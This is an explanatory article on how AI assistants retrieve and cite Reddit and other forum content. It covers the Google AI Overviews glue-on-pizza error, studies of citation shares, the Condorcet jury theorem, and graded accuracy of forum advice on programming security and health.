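# How retrieving live forum content affects the truthfulness of AI assistant answers

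## How does a forum post end up in an AI assistant's answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often search the web before they answer a question. Some of the results are forum content, which means posts, comments and answers that the public writes on discussion and question sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and Quora, or in threads on Facebook and X. The assistant then writes an answer in its own words, usually with links to its sources. Researchers often measure the broader category of user-generated content (UGC), which also includes wikis, videos and other pages that the public can write or edit.

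Forum posts are useful to an assistant, as they are to a person, because someone has usually had the same problem and written down what worked. But forums are open, so they also contain jokes, outdated advice, guesses and disguised advertising. People reading a thread can use the usernames, dates, replies and vote score (upvotes minus downvotes) to decide which posts to discount, but people reading the assistant's answer may see only one confidently worded paragraph and a link. How far to trust that paragraph depends on how the assistant found the posts and used them to write its answer.

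### From the question to a cited answer

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model when a question is asked and adding it to the model's input. Generating an answer from that input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the standard design as a store of documents, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every document into embeddings, long lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, and returns the passages closest to the question. The store is typically a fixed collection that few people can write to, such as a company's manuals. Assistants that search the open web use a search engine instead of a fixed store, and they often run many searches, while the standard design runs one.

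For one of their questions, Zhang and colleagues asked Co-STORM, an openly available deep-research agent, for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations.

The agent begins by writing search queries. A simple assistant may write a single query close to the user's words. A deep-research agent splits the question into parts and may send dozens of queries. Their wording changes from run to run, so nobody can list them in advance. A search engine, or a data feed that the company has licensed, then returns pages. For the Austin question, these included a blogger's list of Tex-Mex places, the website of one of the restaurants, and a thread from r/austinfood, a Reddit community ("subreddit") about eating in the city.

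The system then keeps some passages and drops the rest. It may rank a page too low to use, cut it short or filter it out, so a page that the search returned can still have no effect on the answer. The model writes its answer from the passages that remain. Co-STORM's report cited the blogger for Matt's El Rancho, the restaurant's own site for Suerte and the Reddit thread for El Naranjo. It called El Naranjo "highly recommended" for its Oaxacan cooking, but a reader would have to open the link to learn whether one commenter or forty recommended it.

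AI systems differ in how much of a thread the model sees. A search engine returns a short extract of each page, called a snippet, and some systems use only that. Others open the page and read the full thread. Zhang and colleagues tested agents both ways because the difference changes how much a single comment can affect the answer. In a snippet, one sentence may be the only evidence, without the reply that corrects it. A full thread includes the correction, but the model has to pick it out from perhaps a hundred other comments.

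Forum content can also influence an answer through the model's training. A developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text, which normally includes many forum posts. This changes what the model tends to write, but leaves no reliable record of which post a given claim came from, and the effect stays fixed until the developer trains the model again. A retrieved post appears word for word in the model's input, with an address the system can cite. The same Reddit comment can influence an answer in both ways. If its writer deletes it, the comment will eventually drop out of search results, but whatever the model learned from it in training will remain.

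### The main routes

General assistants with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the broadest route. They can use a forum thread alongside a manufacturer's manual or a health agency's page if the search returns both.

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, whether or not the user wanted one. *AI Overviews*, a 2024 Google post, describes a customized language model integrated with Google Search's existing ranking systems. The model is meant to find relevant, good-quality results in Google's index and to show only information that top results support.

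Reddit Answers searches only Reddit. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of the feature, describes how it takes a short question, retrieves posts and comments from across the site, and returns a single answer in sections. Quotations in the answer link to the original comments, and a panel lists the source threads with their scores and comment counts. This is more information about its sources than most assistants offer, but the feature has no outside source to check a comment against.

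Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, draws on X posts as well as the web. This is most useful for breaking news, when there are also the fewest other sources to check a post against.

Two of these companies get forum content partly through contracts with Reddit. In February 2024 Google announced access to Reddit's Data API, which lets Google's software request posts and comments directly from Reddit's. According to Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, the API supplies fresh, structured content in real time, along with signals that help Google to "display, train on, and otherwise use" it. The agreement therefore covers both training and retrieval. Google added that the agreement would not change how it uses public Reddit pages that its crawler can reach. In its own post, quoted in BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*, Reddit stressed access to "new,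 constantly evolving, and dynamic" posts and comments.

Reddit's agreement with OpenAI followed in May. It gives OpenAI the same kind of API access, so that ChatGPT can show Reddit content, "especially on recent topics" (Reddit and OpenAI, 2024). The joint announcement doesn't mention training, although press coverage tends to treat both deals as sales of training data. As TechSpot noted, Reddit still generally requires companies to get its approval before using its API commercially.

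The terms may soon change. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) valued the two agreements at hundreds of millions of dollars and described talks about new ones. Reddit reported its results on July 30, 2026 without a new deal, and its shares fell 21% the next day. Besides fees, Reddit's executives want chatbots to show users when an answer draws on Reddit and to give them a way to reach the site. Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, quoted the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit," and reported rumors of a break with Google.

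In October, MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit plans to retire its RSS feeds in November 2026 and its older public data API in March 2027. The RSS feeds list new posts for any program that requests them. Companies with agreements will keep their access, while others will presumably rely more on search engines and crawled pages. The change may also affect research, since Goyal and colleagues collected their threads through Reddit's official API.

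### What "live" means in practice

Web search gives an assistant roughly current information, as companies often say, but a search engine answers from its own stored copy of the web, and its copy of a thread is only as recent as the crawler's last visit. An assistant may therefore miss a correction posted a few hours earlier or retrieve a comment that has since been deleted. Licensed feeds shorten the delay, which is presumably why the Google and OpenAI announcements both emphasize freshness.

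A page fetched today may also contain outdated information, because forum threads stay retrievable for years after the last reply. An old thread can outrank newer material if its title closely matches the question, even when its advice about software, prices or opening hours is no longer correct.

Forum threads change as users add replies, moderators remove old ones, and votes move comments up and down, so two people who ask the same question a month apart may get answers based on different versions of the same discussion. When Goyal and colleagues sent each query to Reddit Answers three times in a row, the answers still differed, mainly because the retrieved material did. A screenshot of one answer, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of what the next user will see.

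### Accuracy, groundedness and calibration

People who argue about whether an assistant's answer was "right" are often talking about different properties. Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within them, that are correct. Groundedness is whether the cited source supports the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. Calibration is the match between how confident answers are and how often they are right: of all the answers that an assistant gives with 80% confidence, 80% should turn out to be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

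P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether each of ten small museums opens on Mondays. For each museum, the assistant finds one comment on a travel forum in which a visitor says it does. The assistant repeats the comment and links to it. Four of the museums have changed their hours since the comments were posted.

All ten citations support the answers they accompany, so groundedness is 100%, but accuracy is only 60%. If every answer reads "Yes, it is open on Mondays", the assistant is poorly calibrated, because it sounds almost certain about claims that are wrong 40% of the time. If it instead says each time that there is about a 60% chance that the museum opens on Mondays, because the only evidence is an old comment, its best guess is still "open" and its accuracy is unchanged, but its confidence now matches that accuracy. An answer can also be accurate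 but ungrounded, as when the assistant correctly remembers from training that an eleventh museum is closed on Mondays but links to a thread about a different museum.

From here on, "truthfulness" means both accuracy and calibration, or saying what is true with no more confidence than the evidence allows. Groundedness helps a reader check an answer, but an answer that repeats a false comment is still false, as Google's experience in the spring of 2024 showed.

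### The glue on the pizza

That May, Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Soon afterwards, a user searched for help with cheese that would not stick to pizza. One suggestion was to "add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce" for extra tackiness, as 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* reported. The source was almost certainly a comment, then 11 years old, by the Reddit user named in that headline. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* showed the two texts side by side. The comment was a joke that few readers of the thread can have missed, saying that the glue would "add a little unique flavor" and expressing a preference for Elmer's school glue.

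Many screenshots of absurd overviews circulated in those weeks, and Google said that many of them were fake. The glue answer was real, and Google's own post lists it as a case in which an overview drew on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from discussion forums. The 404 Media headline connects the answer to Google's licensing payments, reportedly $60 million a year, but the joke could have surfaced without a contract. Google's ordinary crawler could reach an old public comment, and Google describes AI Overviews as working from the search index.

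Google defended AI Overviews by saying that they generally do not "hallucinate", or make things up, because web results back what they show. That was correct in this case, since a web page did recommend glue. The answer was grounded in a source but false, and it was written in the same even tone as any other cooking tip.

The forum post could have failed to appear at several points. Google could have shown no overview for the query, and one of its later fixes was to detect nonsensical questions and not show overviews for them. But the pizza question made sense, and it did not involve a "data void", Google's term for a gap like the one around the month's other famous example, "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked that question before, almost no serious page discussed it, and a satirical article republished on the site of a geological software company had filled the gap.

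The choice of thread was also reasonable. Its title, according to downes.ca, was "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", which closely matched the user's problem. The thread also contained a sensible answer. The top comment, as Futurism's *In Deep Dish* pointed out, was "Too much sauce, bro." A ban on forum pages would have blocked this answer along with the suggestion to use glue.

The choice of passage looks like the clearest failure. The joke had only eight upvotes at the time, and another comment appeared above it. A system that retrieved the whole thread and favoured the top comment would have got this answer right, though votes may not be a reliable guide in general. A system that retrieved only an extract may not have had the other comment available. Google has not said whether its system retrieved the whole thread or only an extract.

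The model could still have caught the error while writing. Any large language model of 2024 had enough training to produce the sentence "do not eat glue" if someone asked, but in this case the answer followed the retrieved text. Tying the model closely to its sources, which is meant to prevent invention, may also have made it less likely to reject a ridiculous source. The last safeguard was the reader, who would probably have laughed at the comment on Reddit, under that username, but the overview removed most of the cues that it was a joke. Futurism made the same complaint, pointing out that people who add the word "Reddit" to an ordinary search can at least see who wrote the comment.

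Google reported more than a dozen technical changes. The ones it described limit the use of satire as a source, limit user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice, and restrict which queries trigger an AI overview. None of these trains the model to treat retrieved text as possibly false.

News sites then wrote about the glue, their articles entered the index, and 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews had begun to use those articles to recommend glue again. When reporters at Fortune (2024) tried similar searches that June, no overview came up, and a Google spokesperson said the company was still refining when overviews appear. Live retrieval can cause this problem because a page that debunks a claim also repeats it, and a system that matches on topic can pick up the claim without the correction.

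These events show what one system did in its first weeks, not what assistants do now. Google initially pulled back. Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews* reported that the share of searches with an overview fell from 27% to 11% within a week of launch, and that Reddit and Quora later almost disappeared as sources. By October 2025, however, Reddit was again among the most cited sites in AI Overviews, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*.

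## How often do assistants draw on forums?

Those swings in AI Overviews suggest that any single figure for how often assistants use forums soon goes out of date. Figures from the same year also vary, from almost none of an assistant's citations to more than a third of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues asked five deep-research agents 176 questions on topics such as cancelling a cable contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. They logged every page that the three open agents retrieved, but could see only the citations of the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google. To compare Reddit Answers with general models, Goyal and colleagues sent 1,000 advice questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, which lets developers call a model from their own software. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 shopping questions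 that people had typed into chatbots and submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini, the OpenAI and Google APIs, and Google Search.

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) asked three models where American and Japanese parties stand on policy, then sorted the cited sites by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Their "low-barrier" group contains forums and social media, but also self-published sites. For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Pew Research Center reran searches that 900 American adults had made in March 2025 and recorded up to three sources from each AI summary.

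Zhang and colleagues repeat the claim that Reddit is the most cited site in AI answers. The claim comes from Profound, a company that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. Profound worked with Reddit on the count, which covers more than four billion citations.

| Count | Questions | System | Measure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Purchases, services, local tips, supplements | Three open research agents | UGC among retrieved pages | 16.7–23.4% |
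| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Gemini Deep Research | UGC among citations | 12.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | OpenAI Deep Research | UGC among citations | 0.4% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Money, health, law, relationships | Two OpenAI models, API | Reddit among citations | 0.4% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Products | AI Overviews | Answers with sources that show Reddit | 35.0% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Same | Gemini app | Answers with sources that show Reddit | 8.0% |
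| Mochizuki and Noguchi | Party policy | GPT-5 | Low-barrier sites among citations | 0.1% or less |
| Mochizuki and Noguchi | Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low-barrier sites among citations | 12.9% (US), 17.2% (Japan) |
| Pew Research Center | Real searches | AI Overviews | Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit among sources | 15% |
| Profound | Mixed, from a marketing firm | Several assistants | Reddit among citations | 3.1% |

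### Different units

Much of the disagreement comes from the units. Reddit ranked first in Profound's ranking with 3.11% of citations, because assistants link to a huge number of sites. YouTube came second with 2.13%. Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) summarized a marketing firm's finding as top models "mostly citing" Reddit and LinkedIn, which is hard to reconcile with shares this small.

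A site's share of answers is usually much higher than its share of citations. If ten answers cite ten pages each, and four of the answers include one Reddit thread, Reddit has 4% of the citations but appears in 40% of the answers. The AI Overviews that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected cited about six pages each, so one thread in 35% of them would be roughly 6% of the cited pages. That is close to the roughly 5% that The Decoder gives for Reddit alone in Pew's count, although Pew looked at searches of all kinds.

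The categories also differ, since Zhang and colleagues count YouTube and Wikipedia as user-generated content (UGC). Reddit made up about 12% of the pages that each of the three open agents retrieved and about 7% of Gemini Deep Research's citations. OmniThink's higher UGC total comes mainly from YouTube.

*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) found that UGC, including personal blogs, supplied 30.9% of the citations in Gemini's answers to American political questions. On Japanese questions, the share was 19.9% for Gemini and 7.2% for OpenAI's model. Zhang and colleagues also quote this earlier study as showing that UGC supplies around 30% of the citations in political answers, but that figure matches only the result for Gemini on American questions.

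### The question and the company

Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people value community advice, so their shares are higher than a random sample of questions would give. Even within their set, the topic made a large difference. STORM, one of the open agents, retrieved 48 UGC pages that each came up for more than one question about cancelling Comcast. Only one UGC page came up more than once for the questions about weight-loss supplements, where health authorities and similar sites seem to fill the results.

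Goyal and colleagues probably also found fewer Reddit citations because of the topics they asked about. They had distilled every question from a real Reddit post, yet only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations were to Reddit. The models cited sites such as irs.gov, cdc.gov and nhs.uk far more often. An official page usually exists and ranks well for a question about tax or a medical symptom, but there is none for choosing a brunch place.

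Google's and OpenAI's systems cite user-generated content at very different rates even on identical questions, so topic can't explain the difference. The share of citations that went to user-generated content was about thirty times as high for Gemini Deep Research as for OpenAI Deep Research. On American politics, Gemini took 12.9% of its citations from low-barrier sites, while GPT-5 took almost none.

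Anthropic's models may receive even less Reddit content. *No, AI doesn't prefer Reddit. Search does*, an analysis by the search-marketing agency Dejan, found no Reddit pages among 139,601 sources that reached them between May and July 2026. Because the models had no Reddit pages to reject, the cause seems to lie in the search service behind them. At the other extreme, Peec AI, another firm that tracks AI answers, reports that Grok restricts a search to Reddit in 10.5% of its chats.

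### App or API

Most people use assistants through an app, while many researchers use an API because it is easier to automate. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* describes a study in which Anthony Lee put 120 product questions to several assistants, both in the browser and through APIs. In the browser, Google's AI Mode cited Reddit for 44% of the questions, Perplexity for 20% and ChatGPT for 17%. Through the APIs, none cited it.

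Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made a much tighter comparison by sending each question to the API a fraction of a second after the app had answered. For Gemini, Reddit was 29 percentage points more likely to appear through the API than in the app, so APIs don't always leave Reddit out. AI Productivity's article doesn't report whether Lee switched web search on for the API calls, and a model that doesn't search can't cite a thread. When Goyal and colleagues let the models decide whether to search, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%.

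For OpenAI, though, a gap in the direction Lee describes is plausible. Even when Goyal and colleagues forced a search, only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 citations were to Reddit, and none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 were. Dejan's API data put Reddit at 0.93% of OpenAI's citations, while firms that track ChatGPT itself have mostly reported between 1% and 4%. The firms used different questions, so this comparison is loose, but it agrees with Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's app and API had on average only 12% of their domains in common for the same question. The app and API may also use different models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal which one serves a logged-out user.

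### Retrieved but not cited

An assistant usually retrieves far more pages than it cites. Through OpenAI's API, the assistant retrieved an average of 37 pages for a product question and cited about three.

ChatGPT cites Reddit pages less often than most other pages it retrieves. Linehan (2026) analysed ChatGPT's records in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, a study for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. ChatGPT labels each retrieved page with the channel that supplied it, and one channel is a dedicated Reddit feed, probably the licensed one. This feed supplied 16.2 million of the 46.8 million pages (about 35%), but ChatGPT cited only 1.93% of the feed's pages. By Linehan's figures, those cited pages account for about 1.3% of all citations. Reddit's total share is at least that high, since threads found through ordinary web search carry a different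 label.

Dejan found a similar pattern through the API. Reddit supplied 19.5% of the pages offered to OpenAI's models. The models cited 0.61% of those Reddit pages, compared with 12.85% of pages from all sites. Both analyses come from businesses that advise clients on how to appear in AI answers, and Dejan notes that its prompts are skewed towards its clients. Still, they accessed OpenAI's systems in different ways, and both found that the models rarely cite the Reddit pages they are offered.

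OpenAI's models may cite few forum pages because special feeds deliver many loosely related pages, most of which are never linked whatever their quality. This is more likely than a bias against forums, because in Dejan's data the models cited a large archive of scientific papers only 0.77% of the time, and in Linehan's the academic channel did worse than the Reddit feed.

The open agents filter out much less UGC between retrieval and citation. In Co-STORM and STORM, UGC made up almost the same share of citations as of retrieved pages. In OmniThink, it fell from 23.4% of retrieved pages to 18.9% of citations. UGC made up 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations, but the agent may have retrieved much more of it.

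### Dates and model versions

ChatGPT's use of Reddit can change within days. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), the tracking firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% between July 18 and August 7, 2026, to 0.52% in mid-August. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Over the same period, Reddit's share fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, so any change was mostly on OpenAI's side. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected their answers a few weeks later, in early September, and repeating their work on ChatGPT in another month might well give a different result.

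A similar episode occurred in autumn 2025, when Profound found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 7% to about 1%, then recovered to about 3%. That October, Axios reported data from the same firm showing a much smaller fall, from 1.8% in June to 1.2%. Both accounts can be correct only if Reddit's share rose sharply over the summer.

The effect of model versions is harder to isolate. Low-barrier sites fell from 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American politics in September 2025 to 12.9% in May 2026. The researchers switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash between those dates, but they also wrote new questions, and Google may have changed its search. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both almost never used Reddit despite being from different generations, which suggests that a newer model alone changes little.

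None of these factors seems enough to explain why some industry counts flatly contradict each other. BrightEdge's *Reddit Citation Patterns in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT cites Reddit 55% more than Google does. BuzzStream's *Reddit & AI Visibility* describes a count of 837 Reddit citations, none of them from ChatGPT. Both firms sell marketing software, and a striking number about Reddit helps them sell it. Their figures are reasonable evidence that assistants cite Reddit, but they are a poor guide to how much.

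### The most exposed questions

Assistants draw on forums most when users ask what to buy, especially when they want a verdict on a particular product. In Lee's study, Google's AI Mode cited Reddit for 71% of questions like "is X worth it?", and Perplexity did so for 46%. In the count that BuzzStream describes, 83% of Reddit citations came from questions that compared brands. Novi, which helps consumer brands appear in AI answers, reported that Reddit was the leading source among 10.7 million ChatGPT citations on beauty products (PPC Land, 2026). Each of these sources is weak, but the AI Overviews that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected for a noncommercial academic audit support the same conclusion.

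Assistants also draw on forums for practical problems on which customers know more than the company admits, and for matters of local taste. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, questions about cancelling a subscription, choosing a dating app and finding a restaurant repeatedly brought up the same few UGC pages. BrightEdge says how-to questions account for 32% of ChatGPT's Reddit citations.

Answers about tax, medicine and government policy are less likely to draw on forums, because assistants can cite official pages instead. Pew found that government sites supplied 6% of the sources in AI summaries, compared with 2% in ordinary search results. This protection is uneven, as Gemini's political citations show, and it is probably weaker for questions that official pages don't address, such as what a drug's side effects feel like after a month.

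How often an answer draws on forums depends about as much on the assistant as on the topic. If someone asks whether a vacuum cleaner is worth the money, there is a good chance that Google or Perplexity will draw on a Reddit thread, while Claude probably won't.

### Influence without citation

A citation shows that the system attached a link, but the page may not have shaped the answer. Mochizuki and colleagues compared the sentences of each answer with the pages it cited and found that answers tended to match low-barrier sites less closely than official or academic ones. Some of the low-barrier pages may therefore have contributed little to the answers. But forum posts are also more conversational than an assistant's prose, so a faithful paraphrase of a comment could still score as a poor match.

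The opposite error is to assume that a model didn't use a page because it didn't cite it. A model can take an idea from one page and link to a more respectable one that agrees with it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a planted post can affect a report that never cites it. Linehan concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit to "gauge consensus" before citing someone else. The records don't establish that, because they list the pages available to ChatGPT, and as Linehan points out, it probably never opened some of them.

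Forum posts in a model's training data can influence its answers without being cited, so a citation count of zero doesn't rule out influence. Lee compared the brands that Reddit users favoured in 12 product categories with those that assistants recommended, and found a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. AI Productivity treats this as a sign of Reddit's hidden influence. But Reddit users, professional reviewers and assistants all tend to recommend good products, so the correlation doesn't show whether Reddit influenced the assistants. A better test would compare the same model's answers to the same question with and without the forum pages.

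## When are forum answers right?

Whether forum pages improve an assistant's answer depends partly on how often their posts are right. A well-known mathematical result gives reason to expect crowds to do well, and it also shows when they should do badly.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of being right, and the members judge independently, so learning that one is right reveals nothing about whether the next is. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100% (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

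For an odd number of people n,

P(majority correct) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k people are right. Take eleven people who are each right 60% of the time. The terms for six to eleven correct votes are about 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%, which add up to about 75%. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, eleven people produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

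If the others can see the first person's answer and all ten copy it, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as the first person alone. Five copiers are enough to have the same effect, because the first answer then has six of the eleven votes and the other five people can't change the result. With three copiers, the majority is right about 65% of the time, so most of the benefit of asking eleven people is lost.

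Copying also makes agreement misleading. When eleven independent people of this kind all give the same answer, it is correct about 99% of the time. When ten of them copy the first, all eleven still agree, but the answer is correct only 60% of the time. The vote is eleven to zero in both cases, so an assistant that bases its confidence on the count would be badly calibrated in the second.

People can also make the same mistake without reading one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how shared evidence and shared ways of thinking link people's judgments. If everyone learned a wrong answer from the same outdated manual, they will all repeat it. Some questions are also misleading, so most people get them wrong.

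Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, which are misleading. One person is then right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of eleven about 71%. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches 75%, because the majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem for such cases, in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

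### How a thread differs from a jury

Forum members can skip questions, which helps when the people who do reply are the ones who know the answer. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found no obvious misinformation in Reddit discussions of brain and spine surgery on children. Commenters generally knew the limits of their knowledge and often said that their experience might not match anyone else's. But people who are confident and wrong also reply, while those who are unsure may say nothing, so a thread can look more certain than its readers are.

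Most commenters can also read the earlier replies. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn what others have guessed tend to move towards the more common guesses. If the crowd was already biased, its guesses then cluster more tightly around the wrong answer. But influence can sometimes help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that whether influence helped depended on how far it was concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates were spread. Commenters who can see earlier replies can also correct them with a link or a working example.

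Expertise is also uneven. Suppose that one of the eleven people is right 95% of the time and the other ten only 55%. A simple majority is right about 73% of the time, so a reader would do much better to follow the expert, but only if the reader can tell who the expert is. Forum votes may help with that, but voters also tend to copy one another.

The theorem therefore can't predict how accurate a real thread will be. For that, someone who knows the subject has to grade the answers.

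### Programming

Forums should be good at answering programming questions, because anyone can run the code to see if it works. Security is harder to check this way, since insecure code often runs perfectly. For *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues searched Stack Overflow answers from 2008 to 2017 for Java code that used security libraries. They kept the code that appeared in more than one place and checked 8,690 snippets by hand against a list of known mistakes, such as writing an encryption key into the program. Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about SSL/TLS, the technology that protects connections to websites, 355 of 505 (70%) were insecure.

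The 70% could come about through quick fixes. If an app cannot connect because something is wrong with a server's certificate, the quickest fix is to switch off the certificate check. The error message disappears and the developer is satisfied, but the app will now also connect to an impostor.

Fischer and colleagues looked only at duplicated code on one subject in one programming language, so these rates don't describe Stack Overflow as a whole. They also judged old answers by later standards. For example, they counted a 1,024-bit RSA key as insecure, although such keys were ordinary in 2008.

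The duplicates are a problem in themselves because they look like independent agreement. If a search returns four pages with the same code, all four may come from one person. Some users pasted the same code under several questions, and each answer could earn them more reputation points on the site. Groups of matching insecure snippets had 3.8 copies on average, compared with 3.0 for secure ones.

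Error rates like these also go out of date. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six security studies of Stack Overflow on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. A larger share of the C and C++ code now had vulnerabilities. The two studies of Java cryptography, which is close to what Fischer and colleagues examined, had stable results. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to notice and fix such mistakes. If so, a flaw may survive for years even on a busy site.

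### Health

Researchers have graded health advice on several kinds of forum. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compared six months of advice from two parenting forums with clinical reference works. *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* covers two years of discussions among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms.

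*Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* (Høj, Thomsen and colleagues, 2025) classified comments about asthma, allergies and eczema. In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn, 2023), two psychologists graded statements from two Italian Facebook groups on mental health. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collected 300 photographs of skin problems from Reddit. Three dermatologists compared their own diagnoses with the diagnosis in the highest-voted comment that gave one.

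| Study | Sample | What counted against an answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farrell, BabyCenter | 74 answers with advice | Evidence wholly or partly refuted it | 16.2% |
| Farrell, WhattoExpect | 337 answers with advice | Same | 6.3% |
| Defibrillator message board | 82 pieces of advice | Inappropriate for most patients | 24% |
| Høj and colleagues | 7,515 comments | Any wrong or unproven detail | 12% |
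| Bizzotto and colleagues | 1,534 statements | False, out of place, or wrong in its assumptions or wording | 26.1% |
| Bizzotto and colleagues | Same | False in content | 7.7% |
| Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | 300 top comments | A diagnosis that none of the dermatologists gave | 31% |

The rates on Facebook are lower partly because the researchers counted neutral comments. In the Danish group, 77% of comments were neither useful nor misleading, because they offered sympathy, asked for details or said little. Another 11% were useful and 12% were misleading, so slightly more than half of the comments that conveyed information were misleading. Høj and colleagues separately report that 52% of comments encouraging a change in behaviour were misleading. But those comments made up 23% of the total, the same share as the useful and misleading comments combined, so this is probably the same result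 with the neutral comments left out.

Bizzotto and colleagues found a similar split. Misinformation appeared in 9.2% of emotional support, 44.7% of advice on how to do something and 56.6% of factual advice. It appeared in none of the comments that urged someone to see a professional. An assistant that searches a thread for a fact will normally use a factual comment, so the rates near one half are more relevant than 12% or 26%.

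These rates also depend most on a strict standard. Høj and colleagues counted a comment as misleading if it contained a single unproven detail. Farrell put advice in a separate category when the reference works neither supported nor refuted it, and about a quarter of the advice on each forum fell into that category. Counting it as misleading would raise the misleading shares to about 39% and 31%. If it is left out, the evidence supported 77% of the remaining advice on one forum and 88% on the other. Farrell, a librarian, did all the grading alone.

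In the Italian groups, more than half of the misinformation was information that the psychologists judged out of place. Their example is a member telling another that the symptoms sound like an anxiety disorder, which may well be true, but the member isn't in a position to diagnose it. Only 118 of the 1,534 statements (7.7%) were false in content, so the 26.1% misinformation rate overstates how much was untrue.

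For the skin problems, nobody knew the true diagnosis. All three dermatologists agreed on only 52.3% of the photographs, and they recommended seeing a dermatologist in person in 88.6% of their assessments. Some of the commenters' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable guesses from a blurry picture. The dermatologists could also see the comment before they gave their own diagnosis, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They rated the comments' accuracy at an average of 3.28 on a five-point scale.

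Some results are more favourable, but they come from less demanding tests. *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* (Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues, 2026) collected the top comments on 1,065 posts in r/mentalhealth in August and September 2025. Most of the advice matched clinical guidelines, although some of the advice about crises was too vague or not urgent enough. About a third of all the advice was to seek professional help, which no guideline opposes. The study sorted the advice into categories and compared each category with the guidelines, so it doesn't provide an error rate. For example, it put one commenter's warning against combining two particular drugs under "physical safety" without testing whether the warning was correct.

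*Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) assessed 25 threads on Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient. According to Farrell, the study found that most of the information on HIV, diabetes and chickenpox was reasonably good. Farrell also mentions a forum where retired people discussed type 2 diabetes, and where 74% of the advice fully agreed with best practice and 9% was inaccurate or potentially misleading. Patients who have lived with a common illness for years may know a lot about it.

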